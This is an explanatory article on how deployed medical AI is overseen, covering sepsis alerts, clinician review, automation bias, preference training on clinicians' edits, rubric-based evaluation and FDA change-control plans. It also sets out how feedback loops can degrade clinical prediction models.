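# Clinician feedback, built-in ethical constraints and human oversight in deployed medical AI

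## What clinician feedback, built-in constraints and oversight mean

Medical AI is software that uses patient data to predict illness, interpret scans, write clinical text or, in a few places, carry out a step of care by itself. Much of it is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient, such as a risk score or a suggested diagnosis. People who call these systems safe usually point to some mix of three safeguards: clinicians correct the software and their corrections improve it, developers build limits and ethical aims into it, and a human approves what it produces. A product can have all three and still let an error reach a patient, because the safeguards act at different times and on different things.

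### Four kinds of system

A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to develop a condition. The electronic-records company Epic Systems supplies one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using version 2 of this model in August 2025. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient in the emergency department or on the wards a new score between 0 and 100. An alert appears when the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital, and anything further depends on somebody acting on it.

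An image reader is an AI tool that marks or classifies what it finds in a scan. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an endocrinologist examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo needless care. If she overrides it, she has to document why, reassure the patient, and take the blame if the software turns out to be right.

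A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can write up a visit or draft a reply to a patient. MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) lists answering patients' written queries among the main uses of such models. For example, a patient asks whether to keep taking a tablet, and the LLM drafts an answer for the doctor to edit and send. Any error in the draft is surrounded by fluent prose, with no number or coloured box to draw the doctor's attention to it.

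Other systems take actions themselves. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (January 2026) noted that Utah had begun a pilot with Doctronic in which AI refills prescriptions autonomously. Sensible limits for such a system would include a list of drugs it may renew and a list of circumstances in which it must hand the case to a clinician. Handing over a case because a rule or the system's own uncertainty requires it is called escalation.

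Regulation of these products varies. Diagnostic AI in radiology falls under the rules for medical devices, but Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe risk scores in emergency departments as often home-grown and unregulated, and generative AI in primary care as often general-purpose and unregulated.

### What each safeguard acts on

A feedback loop is any path by which clinicians' reactions or patients' outcomes change how the system later behaves. The path may be short, as when the software adjusts itself from case to case, or long, as when an engineer reads a year of complaints and retrains the model. In both cases, the change comes too late to help the patient whose case prompted it.

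Built-in constraints limit a system's current output, and they can be strict or loose. A strict constraint, or hard limit, is a rule enforced outside the model, so the model cannot trade it off against other aims. The usual example is a maximum dose. Hard limits only help with errors that somebody anticipated. A loose constraint, or ethical objective, is a value that training or a decision rule weighs against other aims. For example, a system may aim to detect a disease equally well in different groups of patients, but this aim can be sacrificed for overall accuracy if accuracy is given enough weight.

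In review, a clinician checks the current output and accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. Changing or rejecting it is called an override. The clinician can consider facts that no rule covers and no database holds, such as how ill the patient looks. But unlike a maximum-dose rule, review depends on one person's attention at one moment.

### Which loop, and in it or on it

"Human in the loop" is the common name for an arrangement in which a person must act before an AI output takes effect. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), the professional body for people who work on health data and software, considers the phrase widely endorsed and poorly defined. In AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions*, a set of proposals on decision support, it splits the one loop into four:

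- The design loop brings clinicians and patients into building the tool and refining it.
- The clinical loop is the point of care. It covers who prompts the software, who receives and interprets the output, how the screen presents it, and whether clinicians accept, modify or override it.
- The governance loop settles which tools go where, who approves them, on what evidence, and which trade-offs are acceptable.
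- The learning loop runs after deployment. It covers who monitors performance, audits accuracy and equity, manages updates, and answers for the model when it changes.

Clinician review happens in the clinical loop, while constraints mostly come from design and governance, long before any patient is involved. The people who could change the model work outside the clinical loop, so a clinician's override doesn't improve the model unless someone reports it to them. AMIA is most concerned about adaptive systems, which keep learning from the cases they process. Their performance can drift and their biases can grow, so within months a hospital may be using a system that behaves differently from the one its committee approved.

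Systems also differ in whether a human has to act at all. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) sets out the usual terms. A system with a human in the loop cannot function without that person's participation, while a human on the loop monitors the system and may step in. AMIA's chart *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* adds the human out of the loop, where the AI decides and acts with no review.

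The practical test of human oversight is what happens when the human does nothing. A draft reply stays unsent until the doctor presses a button. An autonomous refill goes out unless someone stops it, so no human is in the loop, and none is on the loop unless someone is watching the refills. The sepsis score is a mixed case. Patients receive antibiotics only if a clinician orders them, so a human is firmly in the loop for patients who trigger an alert, but clinicians have no alert to review for patients who stay under the threshold.

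### Measuring the software and the reviewer

How often does that silence hide a sick patient? Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, ran the Epic model silently on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. Clinical teams never saw the scores, so the results describe the software alone and not its effect on care. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the hospitalisations. With the alert threshold at 25, the reported rates work out roughly like this for every 1,000 hospitalisations:

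| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, here 20 of 33, or 62%. Specificity is the share of unaffected patients that it does not flag, here 847 of 967, or just under 88%. A false alarm is an alert for a patient who does not have the condition and does not go on to develop it. The table shows 120 false alarms, six for every true alert. The ratio is this high despite the 88% specificity because patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by about 29 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many more false alarms than true alerts.

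Wong and colleagues found similar results at four other US health systems, across 227,091 encounters and after each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, specificity ranged from 83% to 96%, and only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis.

Even the six-to-one figure understates how many false alerts clinicians see, because it counts each hospitalisation once, while clinicians receive every alert separately. When Tuttle and colleagues scored the individual predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They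 suggest this is probably because an early false alarm silences the later, true one. They studied a single hospital group and the untuned version of the model, so the size of the drop may not carry over, but the mechanism would apply to any muted alarm.

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the predicted event happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should develop the condition. A higher Epic score means a higher risk, but the score isn't a percentage, although it looks like one, so a score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% risk. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those thresholds, a patient scoring 30 would have set off an alarm in Michigan but not in Atlanta.

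These measures describe the machine, whereas automation bias is its user's tendency to accept its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), separates errors of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where she fails to act because nothing prompted her. It adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent. As a hypothetical example, if doctors working alone spot 9 of 10 wrong doses but only 6 of the same 10 when software has recommended them, the three extra misses are due to automation bias.

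### One message, three chances to stop an error

Suppose a patient with asthma writes to her clinic that her migraines are back and asks for something to prevent them. An LLM drafts a reply for her doctor and attaches a prescription for propranolol at an ordinary dose. Propranolol is a non-selective beta-blocker, a type of drug that can tighten the airways of people with asthma.

Clinician feedback could have influenced the draft before the LLM wrote it. If other doctors had already deleted propranolol from replies to asthmatic patients, and the developer had used those edits to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, the LLM would have been less likely to suggest the drug. It could still have done so, because past edits change what the model tends to write but don't guarantee that any particular message will be safe.

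The next chance to catch the problem is a check of the draft against her record. The FDA gives almost this case as an example of decision support: software that notifies a professional that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker. The doctor can dismiss that warning, but a developer could turn it into a hard limit that blocks the prescription until the conflict is resolved. Both versions work only if the asthma diagnosis is recorded where the software checks for it. If the diagnosis appears only in a scanned letter from another hospital, the draft passes the check. It also passes a maximum-dose rule, because the dose is within the limit.

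The doctor is then the last safeguard. She may remember the patient's inhaler, or open the chart and find the letter, and delete the drug before it reaches the patient. But if this is her fortieth message of the evening and no warning has appeared, she may assume that the record is clear. Sending the prescription would be an error of commission, and leaving the chart unopened would be an error of omission. In that case, the failed check has made her review worse, so the two safeguards don't work independently. Multiplying their miss rates as if they did would greatly underestimate the risk in this example.

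Her decision can then serve as feedback. If she deletes the drug, the edit helps the next asthmatic patient only if the system records it, preferably with her reason, and someone uses that record. If she sends the draft unchanged, the system logs an approval.

### The dispute over clinician review

Official bodies rely heavily on clinicians to oversee medical AI. WHO's 2021 guidance made protecting human autonomy its first principle, because people must remain in control of medical decisions, as UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021) reported. The FDA's non-binding guidance repeatedly describes outputs that a health professional should have "reviewed, revised, and finalized". Review also helps determine what the agency regulates. Software can fall outside the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, a clinician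 can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. The FDA does not think this condition holds for urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review.

Some critics doubt that clinician review protects patients. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think it is too weak to serve as a failsafe. In their view, it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and cannot reliably catch errors in complex software while also caring for patients. A Lancet viewpoint, summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*, goes further and calls such oversight symbolic.

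*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 JAMA essay co-written by the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel, argues that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, human corrections will tend to make the results worse. The American Medical Association, which represents physicians and has a stake in the answer, disagrees. "Physicians have to be in the loop," its chief executive John Whyte said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

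The essay's argument depends on the word "consistently". *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but points out that studies of such tasks reflect neither the breadth nor the depth of clinical practice. The propranolol error occurred because a letter never made it into the searchable record, and a reasoning test that supplies all the facts would not detect that weakness.

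AMIA takes a position between the critics. It would keep the clinician's check but stop treating it as sufficient, because she sees too little of the system in any one encounter. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. The doctor with forty messages has the authority and a button to press, but she may well lack the knowledge and the time.

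## How clinicians' corrections change a deployed system

The doctor's deletion of propranolol can help the next patient with asthma only if the developer records it, works out what went wrong, changes the system, tests the new version on past cases and releases it. Somebody then has to check that the fix keeps working. A correction can be lost at any of these steps.

Few developers have published figures for the whole path from clinicians' feedback to a changed system. Canvas Medical, an electronic-records company in San Francisco, has done so for Hyperscribe, a tool that turns speech in a consultation into entries in the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company collected complaints, fixed faults and tested seven versions, and it reports a large improvement. The paper shows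 convincingly that a company can run such a process, but its evidence that clinicians' comments improved the notes is much weaker.

### Recording the correction

The doctor's correction can reach the developer in several forms. A thumbs-down shows only that something was wrong. Her edited draft shows which words she removed, but not whether she removed them because of the asthma, a low blood pressure or a dislike of the drug. A typed override reason ("asthma, see old letter") explains why, if she has time to type it. A rubric, which is a list of criteria that clinicians write for a case, takes the most work, but the developer can reuse it to score drafts that no clinician has seen.

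Clinicians also disagree with each other, and a hurried correction may be wrong. In *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, a paper about software that outlines structures in scans, Zhu (2026) therefore proposes storing each correction with its author, form, time and degree of confidence.

Hyperscribe's users could type comments during or after a visit, and they submitted 107 between September and December 2025. One clinician wrote that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, the software recorded them as hers. Another found the treatment plan far too brief. A third could not stop a paused recording without resuming it first.

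### Finding the cause

The same bad draft can have different causes. If the asthma diagnosis was in the chart and the model didn't use it, better instructions or more training may help. If the diagnosis was only in the scanned letter, retraining won't help, and the developer has to add the letter's contents to the record.

Hyperscribe can log each stage of its work separately, which makes errors easier to trace. It turns audio into a transcript, the transcript into instructions such as "add a diagnosis", the instructions into filled-in fields, and the fields into chart entries. The engineers traced the error about the father to the second stage, where the prompt (the written instructions given to the model) was vague about who was speaking. They rewrote the prompt to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech-to-text service that was better at telling speakers apart.

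Shah and colleagues sorted their investigations into six outcomes: a fix, a request for more information from the clinician, an explanation to the clinician, a new feature request, a custom setting, or a longer investigation. Their breakdown by theme lists 19 outcomes. Explanations were the most common, with seven, and six were fixes. The vendor gave an explanation when it judged that the software was working as designed and the clinician had expected something else. That judgment may often be fair, but the vendor decides which complaints are misunderstandings.

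### Making the change

The developer's fix depends on the cause of the error. Changing a prompt is quick, and the engineers fixed the mix-up over speakers within one release cycle. A rule can block propranolol for anyone with recorded asthma. If a risk score raises too many alarms, like the sepsis model, the developer can change its threshold. Retraining changes the model itself and can use pairs of outputs that clinicians have ranked.

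For each input, a clinician compares two outputs and picks the better one, which is often easier than writing a model answer. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a second model to predict people's preferences, and then train the LLM to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the second model. Their method, DPO for short, adjusts the LLM so as to minimise a single quantity, the loss:

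$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log q(y_w)-\log q(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The propranolol case can supply the pair:

- $x$ is the input: the patient's message about her migraines, plus a chart that lists her asthma.
- $y_w$ is the output that the clinician preferred, here a reply offering an appointment to discuss medicines that are safe with asthma.
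- $y_l$ is the output that she rejected, the reply with propranolol.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole collection of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes $y$ when given $x$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
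- $q(y)$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$: how many times as likely the model in training is to write $y$ as the reference model.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the training holds the model to the frozen copy.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

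At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms equal 0, and the loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the safe reply and cuts that of the propranolol reply to a quarter of its starting value, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1\times(\log 2-\log 0.25)$, or about 0.21. The loss falls to about 0.59.

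The formula assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Each reply has a hidden reward, and the probability that a clinician prefers one reply to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues then consider the model that would maximize reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for differing from the frozen copy. For that model, the reward of any reply equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the input. Both replies answer the same message, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving only the two ratios in the loss.

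Each training step makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training with this method as simpler and more stable than with the older one. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about prescribing.

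A doctor's edit can be treated as a preference pair, with her version as $y_w$ and the original draft as $y_l$. In the standard recipe the model writes both outputs, but here the doctor wrote one of them. When the pairs come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the preferred answers, and a developer using edited drafts would have reason to do the same. The loss also doesn't include the doctor's reason for preferring her version, so if the safe replies in the collection also happen to be longer, the model may learn to write long replies. This training can't replace a hard limit either, because a reply that is a quarter as likely as before will still appear sometimes.

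### Testing on stored cases

Before releasing a change, developers need to know whether it helped and whether it broke something else. Having doctors read thousands of notes for every new version would be too slow, so developers have doctors write rubrics once and use an LLM to apply them.

The best-known example is HealthBench, a public test from OpenAI. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and was built with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. A model answers the last message in each conversation. A criterion might require the answer to include a particular fact or avoid jargon. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that GPT-4.1 then decides which of the physicians' criteria the answer meets,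 and the score compares the points earned with the maximum possible.

OpenAI also used HealthBench to test whether doctors' edits still improve a model's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024, but that by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians without human help. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers. GPT-4.1 was also both one of the models tested and the grader. In 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 beats doctors on it, even when the doctors have unlimited time and internet access.

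An average score can hide poor answers in the cases that matter most. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench scores fell by a third when measured by worst-case performance, and that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. A developer who released the version with the best average could easily release one that is worse in emergencies.

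Hyperscribe's rubrics are tied more closely to one product. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, a companion paper, describe how 20 clinicians wrote them for 823 cases, of which 736 came from real visits by 168 patients and 87 were synthetic. For each case, two clinicians worked separately. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the software, marked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria. An LLM then judged how fully a note met each criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1:

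$$S(n,R)=100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $S(n,R)$ is the score of note $n$ on rubric $R$, $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is the LLM's judgement. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recording that it was the father who had depression, 3 for recording the new dose, and 2 for not repeating what is already in the chart. A note that fails only the first criterion scores 50%. The weights reflect values as well as facts, because someone had to decide that recording who had depression matters more than recording the dose.

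A rubric was valid only if the LLM, applying it three times to each note, always scored the clinician's best note above the worst. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, about 3,060 passed, and the team selected 1,646, two for each case. The work took 919 hours, or about 18 minutes per rubric that passed. This test disadvantaged clinical judgements that are hard to put into words, and the clinicians named treatment plans, including medication changes and follow-up, as particularly hard. Some felt they were inventing "a distinction without a difference" to separate the scores.

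The two clinicians on a case agreed only moderately. The companion paper reports a median Kendall's tau of 0.55 in the baseline test, on a scale where 1 means two rankings match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. Ignoring ties, the two clinicians' rubrics put roughly three out of four pairs of notes in the same order. Rubrics written by OpenAI's o3 cost about 2 cents each, against $29.50 for a clinician's. On the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the o3 rubrics agreed with clinicians less well than clinicians agreed with each other, and on the last three they agreed as well or slightly better.

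Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to the notes becoming too uniformly good to rank and partly to "LLM rubric improvement". But o3 wrote one rubric per case and the team reused it throughout, so the rubrics could not have improved and the change must have come from the notes. Cheap rubrics let a developer test more cases, but they are not yet a reason to stop asking clinicians for their judgment.

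### Did the feedback improve Hyperscribe?

For each of the seven versions, Hyperscribe wrote ten notes per case, five with OpenAI models and five with Anthropic models. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%:

| Version | Main change | Median score | A quarter of scores fell below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Structured fields | 83.6% | 50.0% |
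| 4 | Section-by-section detection | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Newer underlying models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

After three rounds of engineering, the median was slightly lower than at the start, but it rose by 11 points when the team moved to newer models. Shah and colleagues also conclude from this rise that better models did more than prompts or structure. OpenAI and Anthropic built those models, and Hyperscribe's 107 comments did not contribute to the gain. The clinicians' rubrics were useful for detecting the improvement, but they did not cause it.

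The prompt changes may still have been worthwhile. Rare faults have little effect on a median, and only 8 of the 107 comments concerned words credited to the wrong speaker, so fixing that problem completely might not have changed the median. The weakest notes were better with version 4 than with version 3. Complaints about wrong speakers also dropped to two after the engineers rewrote the prompt and changed the speech service, but because they made both changes, it is impossible to tell which one helped.

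The other main result is that the share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, while the share of positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. These percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September, 11 of them reporting errors, and 20 in December, 6 of them reporting errors. If the counts were that small, a few cheerful users could account for much of the shift.

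The share of comments that are complaints can fall even if the software's error rate stays the same. Suppose the software makes 50 errors per 1,000 notes in both September and December. In September, users report 11 errors and make 3 other comments. In December, they report 6 errors and make 14 other comments. The complaint share falls from 79% to 30%. Calculating an error rate requires the total number of notes, including those nobody commented on, and comments don't capture errors that clinicians miss.

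Shah and colleagues answer part of this. They say that comments kept coming and that users moved from reporting faults to requesting features, which is a reasonable point against the idea that users simply lost interest in a bad product. Volunteered comments are still not a measurement, though, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the early adopters who wrote them may be unusually keen.

The complaint share also gives every comment the same weight. Shah and colleagues list "cross-patient data contamination", whose cause was unclear, as an example of a problem that needed longer investigation. If that means one patient's data appeared in another's record, it is far more dangerous than an awkward pause button, but the complaint share counts a comment about either one equally.

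Four of the nine authors are employees or contractors of Canvas Medical and developed Hyperscribe, the other five helped to evaluate the rubrics, and the company paid for the work. These ties don't make the figures wrong, and outsiders can check some of the work because the source code is public. An independent team could settle the main question with a fairly small study. It would sample notes at random from before and after a prompt change, keep the underlying model the same, and have clinicians who don't know which notes are which count the errors. The team should also look at sicker patients, since only 4.4% of the stored cases were high-acuity, and at whether care improved, since the rubrics score how faithfully a note records a visit and can give a perfect score to an accurate record of a bad medical decision.

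### Releasing updates to a regulated device

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every batch of clinicians' corrections led to such a change, the maker would have to apply each time before releasing it to the patients who might benefit. A law passed in December 2022 offers an alternative, which is to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the changes described in it without applying again.

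The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first lists the planned changes, which should be few, specific and testable. The second, the protocol, describes how the maker will handle data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and roll out the update. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

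The maker of the thyroid image reader that flagged a harmless cyst gains a correctly labelled image each time an endocrinologist overrides a flag and a biopsy proves her right. Its plan might let it retrain the reader on such images every year and release the new version if it still catches at least 95% of cancers and raises fewer false alarms than the old one. The FDA wants the test data to be data that was not used in training, generally from different hospitals. The plan couldn't cover a move from thyroid nodules to breast lumps, because the device has to keep its intended use.

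Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers writing for the firm Ballard Spahr, stress that the changes must follow the plan exactly. If the maker departs from it, the FDA can generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded and may seize it or go to court. The label should tell users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change how it performs, so the endocrinologist may learn that her image reader has changed.

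The plan may also let software update itself or adapt differently at different hospitals. The FDA is open to this but treats it as more complicated, and suggests that makers limit what automatic updates can change.

The plan's main strength is that it fixes the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, so a company with a disappointing new version can't decide that 93% was good enough. The requirement to be specific may be hard to meet for products built on other companies' LLMs. Hyperscribe's big gain came from swapping in newer models, and it is hard to see how a device maker could describe in any detail a model that its supplier hasn't built yet.

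### Watching the new version and undoing a bad update

Monitoring after release often measures what is easy to log. In Hyperscribe's experiments, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit at least one technical error, and automatic retries brought the completion rate to 99.6%. But a completed note can still wrongly attribute a father's illness to the patient. Someone has to keep checking the content to catch such errors, and be able to restore the earlier version.

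Zhu proposes a safeguard for software that adapts to a clinician's corrections while she works. The system saves its state, applies her correction provisionally, and submits the result to a separate monitor. If the monitor rejects it, the system returns to the saved state and either asks her another question or passes the case on for full review. The monitor's makers must calibrate it on separate data and keep its settings fixed, so that it never learns from the correction it is checking. Otherwise a mistaken correction could skew both the model and the monitor, and the monitor would approve the mistake.

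A second safeguard covers cases nobody is currently looking at. The system keeps a fixed set of reference cases and penalizes an update that worsens performance on them by more than a set tolerance. This guards against a model that learns the unusual anatomy of one surgeon's patients but gets worse on everyone else's. Zhu also wants developers to publish how often the system rolls back updates, since a system that never does has "either a perfect update rule or an inert monitor".

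Most corrections would last only until the case is closed. A correction would change the shared system only if several clinicians had independently made it in similar cases. If only one clinician kept making it, it would change only the outputs she sees. Where clinicians consistently disagreed, the system would send future cases of that kind to a person.

All of this is a proposed design for image outlining only, and nobody has yet shown that it works on patients. The frozen monitor can also go out of date when a hospital buys a new scanner. Zhu concedes that the rule on shared learning will delay lessons from a lone specialist who is right. That delay may be acceptable for the outline of a tumour. It would be harder to justify for propranolol and asthma, because a single doctor's deletion, with her reason attached, is enough for an engineer to look up the contraindication and write the rule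 that week.

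## How feedback can teach the system the wrong thing

An engineer can check the propranolol deletion against a drug reference, but most feedback can't be checked that way. Developers train a risk score on patient outcomes, which the score's own alerts affect. They train an image-reading system on labels that doctors may have chosen after seeing its flag. Retraining on such data can make a good system worse even if everyone involved has done their job well.

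### Success that erases its own evidence

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of deteriorating without extra care, so 300 of them would deteriorate. A model correctly estimates their risk at 30%, above the hospital's alert threshold of 20%. Clinicians respond to the alerts, and their treatment prevents 60% of the events, so the records show only 120 patients deteriorating. A model retrained on those records estimates such patients' risk at 12%. That estimate is correct for patients who get an alert and treatment, but it is below the threshold, so the next 1,000 patients get no alert. If clinicians rely on the alerts, 300 of those patients deteriorate.

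Adding the new records to the old ones only delays the problem. The original 1,000 patients and the first 1,000 treated ones had 420 events, a rate of 21%, which is just high enough to trigger the alert. After another 1,000 treated patients, the rate falls to 18% and the alert stops.

Treatment can hide risk like this even when no AI is in use. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Their risk looked lower because hospitals had been treating them more intensively.

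In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what happens when a model's predictions prompt treatment. They trained a model to predict death, then simulated clinicians acting on its predictions by changing the recorded outcome to survival for a chosen share of the deaths it had correctly predicted. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

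In their preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), one round of retraining cut specificity in the Boston data from 0.44 to 0.27, with only 5% of the predicted deaths averted. For every 1,000 survivors, that means 730 false alarms instead of 560. The published paper reports that specificity fell by between 9% and 39% after one retraining. The 39% appears to be the Boston drop of 0.17 divided by the original 0.44.

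The harm appeared as false alarms because the team set the threshold each time to catch 90% of deaths. A hospital that kept its threshold fixed could miss patients instead, as in the example above, because the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

Averted deaths may not explain the whole drop. The team also changed the recorded outcome to death for 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk, to represent patients whom clinicians neglect because of a reassuring score. If about one patient in ten dies, this changes nearly as many records as averting 5% of the predicted deaths.

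One model can also make another less accurate by changing the data it relies on. In a second simulation, clinicians used a model to predict kidney injury, which can be fatal. Some patients who would have died therefore survived, and a model trained on their records to predict death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. In a third, two models ran at the same time, and treatment prompted by one changed the patient's condition before anyone used the other's prediction. Each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

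These results come from simulations in which the researchers chose how often clinicians acted and how often acting helped. Vaid and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely know either number in advance, so the size of the effect in a working intensive-care unit could be quite different.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

The opposite error happens when a poor prognosis leads to less treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre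 withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

Suppose there are 500 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours but doubles six-month survival for fast ones:

| | Slow tumours: alive at six months | Fast tumours: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.60 |
| Only slow tumours treated | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.71 |

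AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, 100 more people die within six months under the new policy, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The policy harmed the patients the model had already ranked lowest, so their deaths make the ranking look better.

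Doctors do use prognosis to decide whom to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. The score may be harmless, but a good AUC wouldn't establish that. In the researchers' numerical experiments, harmful policies could raise AUC by more than 0.1 without any extreme assumptions about the treatment.

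A falling AUC can also be a good sign. If doctors start giving high-risk patients a beneficial treatment that nobody received before, those patients do better, and the model distinguishes them less well from everyone else. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that an earlier study, which found that Epic's sepsis model had poor accuracy, might be worth reinterpreting with this in mind. The silent run at Tufts doesn't have this ambiguity, because no clinician saw the scores.

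Calibration is more informative, but it can't show whether a model has helped or harmed patients either. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. But the successful alerts in the first example also make the model poorly calibrated, with a predicted risk of 30% and an observed rate of 12%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no useful difference, because either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect.

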